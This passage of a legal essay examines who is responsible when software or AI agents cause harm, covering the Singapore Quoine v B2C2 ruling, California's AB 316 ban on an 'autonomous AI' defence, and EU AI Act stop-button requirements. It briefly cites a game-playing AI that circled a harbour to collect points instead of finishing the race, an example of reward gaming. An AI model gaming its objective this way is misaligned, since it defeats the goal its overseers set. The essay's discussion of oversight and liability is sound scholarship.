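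In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its trading program, so the program lost access to outside prices. The number of orders on the exchange fell. The exchange's system calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans and automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available. That was B2C2's fallback price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12 bitcoins. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

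Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had bought by mistake. It relied on a rule that a mistake about a contract's terms voids the contract if the other side knew of the mistake. But no human at B2C2 had known the trades were happening. The majority consisted of four judges, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020). They reasoned that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's because the software was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input and did only what its programmer had set it to do.

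The court asked whether Boonen had set the fallback price knowing that only a mistaken buyer would accept it, and intending to profit from the mistake. It accepted the trial judge's finding that he had mainly wanted to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. It also held that the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about a term of the contract. Quoine had therefore broken its contract by reversing the trades, but the court overturned a separate finding that Quoine had breached a trust.

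Quoine had the technical power to undo the trades, but that power did not make the trades its own or give it the right to cancel them. An unused power to stop a program could still matter if the person running it knows of a mistake. The court held that the relevant period for such knowledge runs from the programming until the contract is made, so it also counts if that person learns of the mistake during this time and lets the program continue in order to profit.

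The same distinction separates the programmer who recognises the team's database and lets the tests run from the one who is at lunch. Both could have prevented the damage in some way, but only the first knew about it. On the court's approach, failing to stop the software has legal consequences because of what the person knew and intended. The court also attributes that person's knowledge to the company, which does not imply that the person made the trade.

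This approach is harder to apply to language-model agents, because they usually choose their words partly at random and nobody has written their responses in advance. The Singapore case did not involve such systems, but *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses them. A court that traced the coding agent's command back to its developers' intentions would probably find that no developer had thought about this team's database. The part of the rule about later knowledge would be easier to apply, because a user who reads the output, sees the problem and lets the agent continue has the relevant knowledge, however the agent chose its command.

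### California's rule against blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars anyone sued for harm allegedly caused by AI that they developed, modified or used from asserting as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still use other defences, including evidence about causation or whether the harm was foreseeable. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) created the section. According to EPIC, a US privacy organisation, the governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

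Legislators acted before the defence had become common. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis prepared for the final debates, found no defendant who had used it successfully and cited Air Canada as one that had tried. The analysis quotes a news report in which the airline calls its chatbot a "separate legal entity", but in the decision the tribunal uses that phrase to describe what the airline's argument implied.

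Business groups feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even evidence that could show that something else had caused the harm or that another party shared the fault. Amendments in September 2025 clarified that defendants could still present other defences and evidence of others' comparative fault.

Suppose the coding agent's tests had wiped a colleague's records, and the colleague sued the company that made the agent. In California, the company could not escape liability by saying that the agent had decided on its own to run the tests. It could still argue that the programmer had carelessly given the agent a password to the shared database.

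*AB 316* (2025), an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives the reasoning behind the rule. It describes AI systems as tools that people use and denies that they are responsible actors, but it also describes them as acting autonomously. One of its examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling a harbour to collect points instead of finishing the race. The two descriptions are compatible if a system can act without being answerable for what it does. The statute does not settle whether an AI system ever acts. Even if a company's claim that its agent acted autonomously is true, it is not a defence under the law.

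### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The organisation using the system must ensure that someone oversees it.

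Perez points out that the Act does not settle who within an organisation may order a halt, what evidence they need, or what follows if they halt the system too late or without good reason. Public authorities can order a system off the market, but the Act gives them no power to halt it themselves. The Act still goes further than most rules. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, concern a system in operation. A bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order certain shutdowns, but it had not become law when Perez wrote that October.

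People who are given a stop button may not use it well. Perez cites a finding from aviation that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. People also lose concentration when they watch a process that rarely needs them. If something goes wrong, the person at the button may still take the blame. Madeleine Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", someone who absorbs the legal responsibility while having little real control. Giving a tired employee a stop button could therefore change whom people blame for an agent's behaviour without changing how the agent produced it.

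### Who pays and who acted

A ruling about who must pay does not settle whether the AI system acted, because the law often makes one party pay for what another has done. The Assembly committee's analysis mentions strict liability, under which the owner of a dangerous animal can owe damages without having been careless. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner may have to pay for something the dog did.

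Lawmakers also have reasons for assigning liability that apply whether or not AI agents perform actions of their own. The Senate analysis argues that companies will invest more in safety if they have to pay for the harm their systems cause. The Assembly committee asks how injured people would get compensation if a defendant could blame the AI. An AI agent normally has no money, so a judgment against it would compensate nobody.

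We would also learn little from a change in the law about whether an agent's internal processes are its own actions. A legislature could make AI agents legal persons, as legislatures have done with companies, and require each one to carry insurance. The agent that cancelled its tests could then be a defendant, but its reasoning and its connection to the harness would be the same as before.

Some legal questions bear more directly on whether an agent acted. In the Singapore case, the judges asked why the software had offered ether at that price, and explained it by Boonen's purposes. Kelley and List also look for the aims that explain an outcome. For the coding agent, the programmer's request explains why it was working on the tax calculation, and the developers' choices explain why it could run tests at all. Neither fully explains why it cancelled the run after reading the first lines of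 output. If the best explanation is that the agent had the goal of protecting the team's data, that is evidence that the cancellation was its own action, regardless of who would have had to pay if it had cancelled too late.
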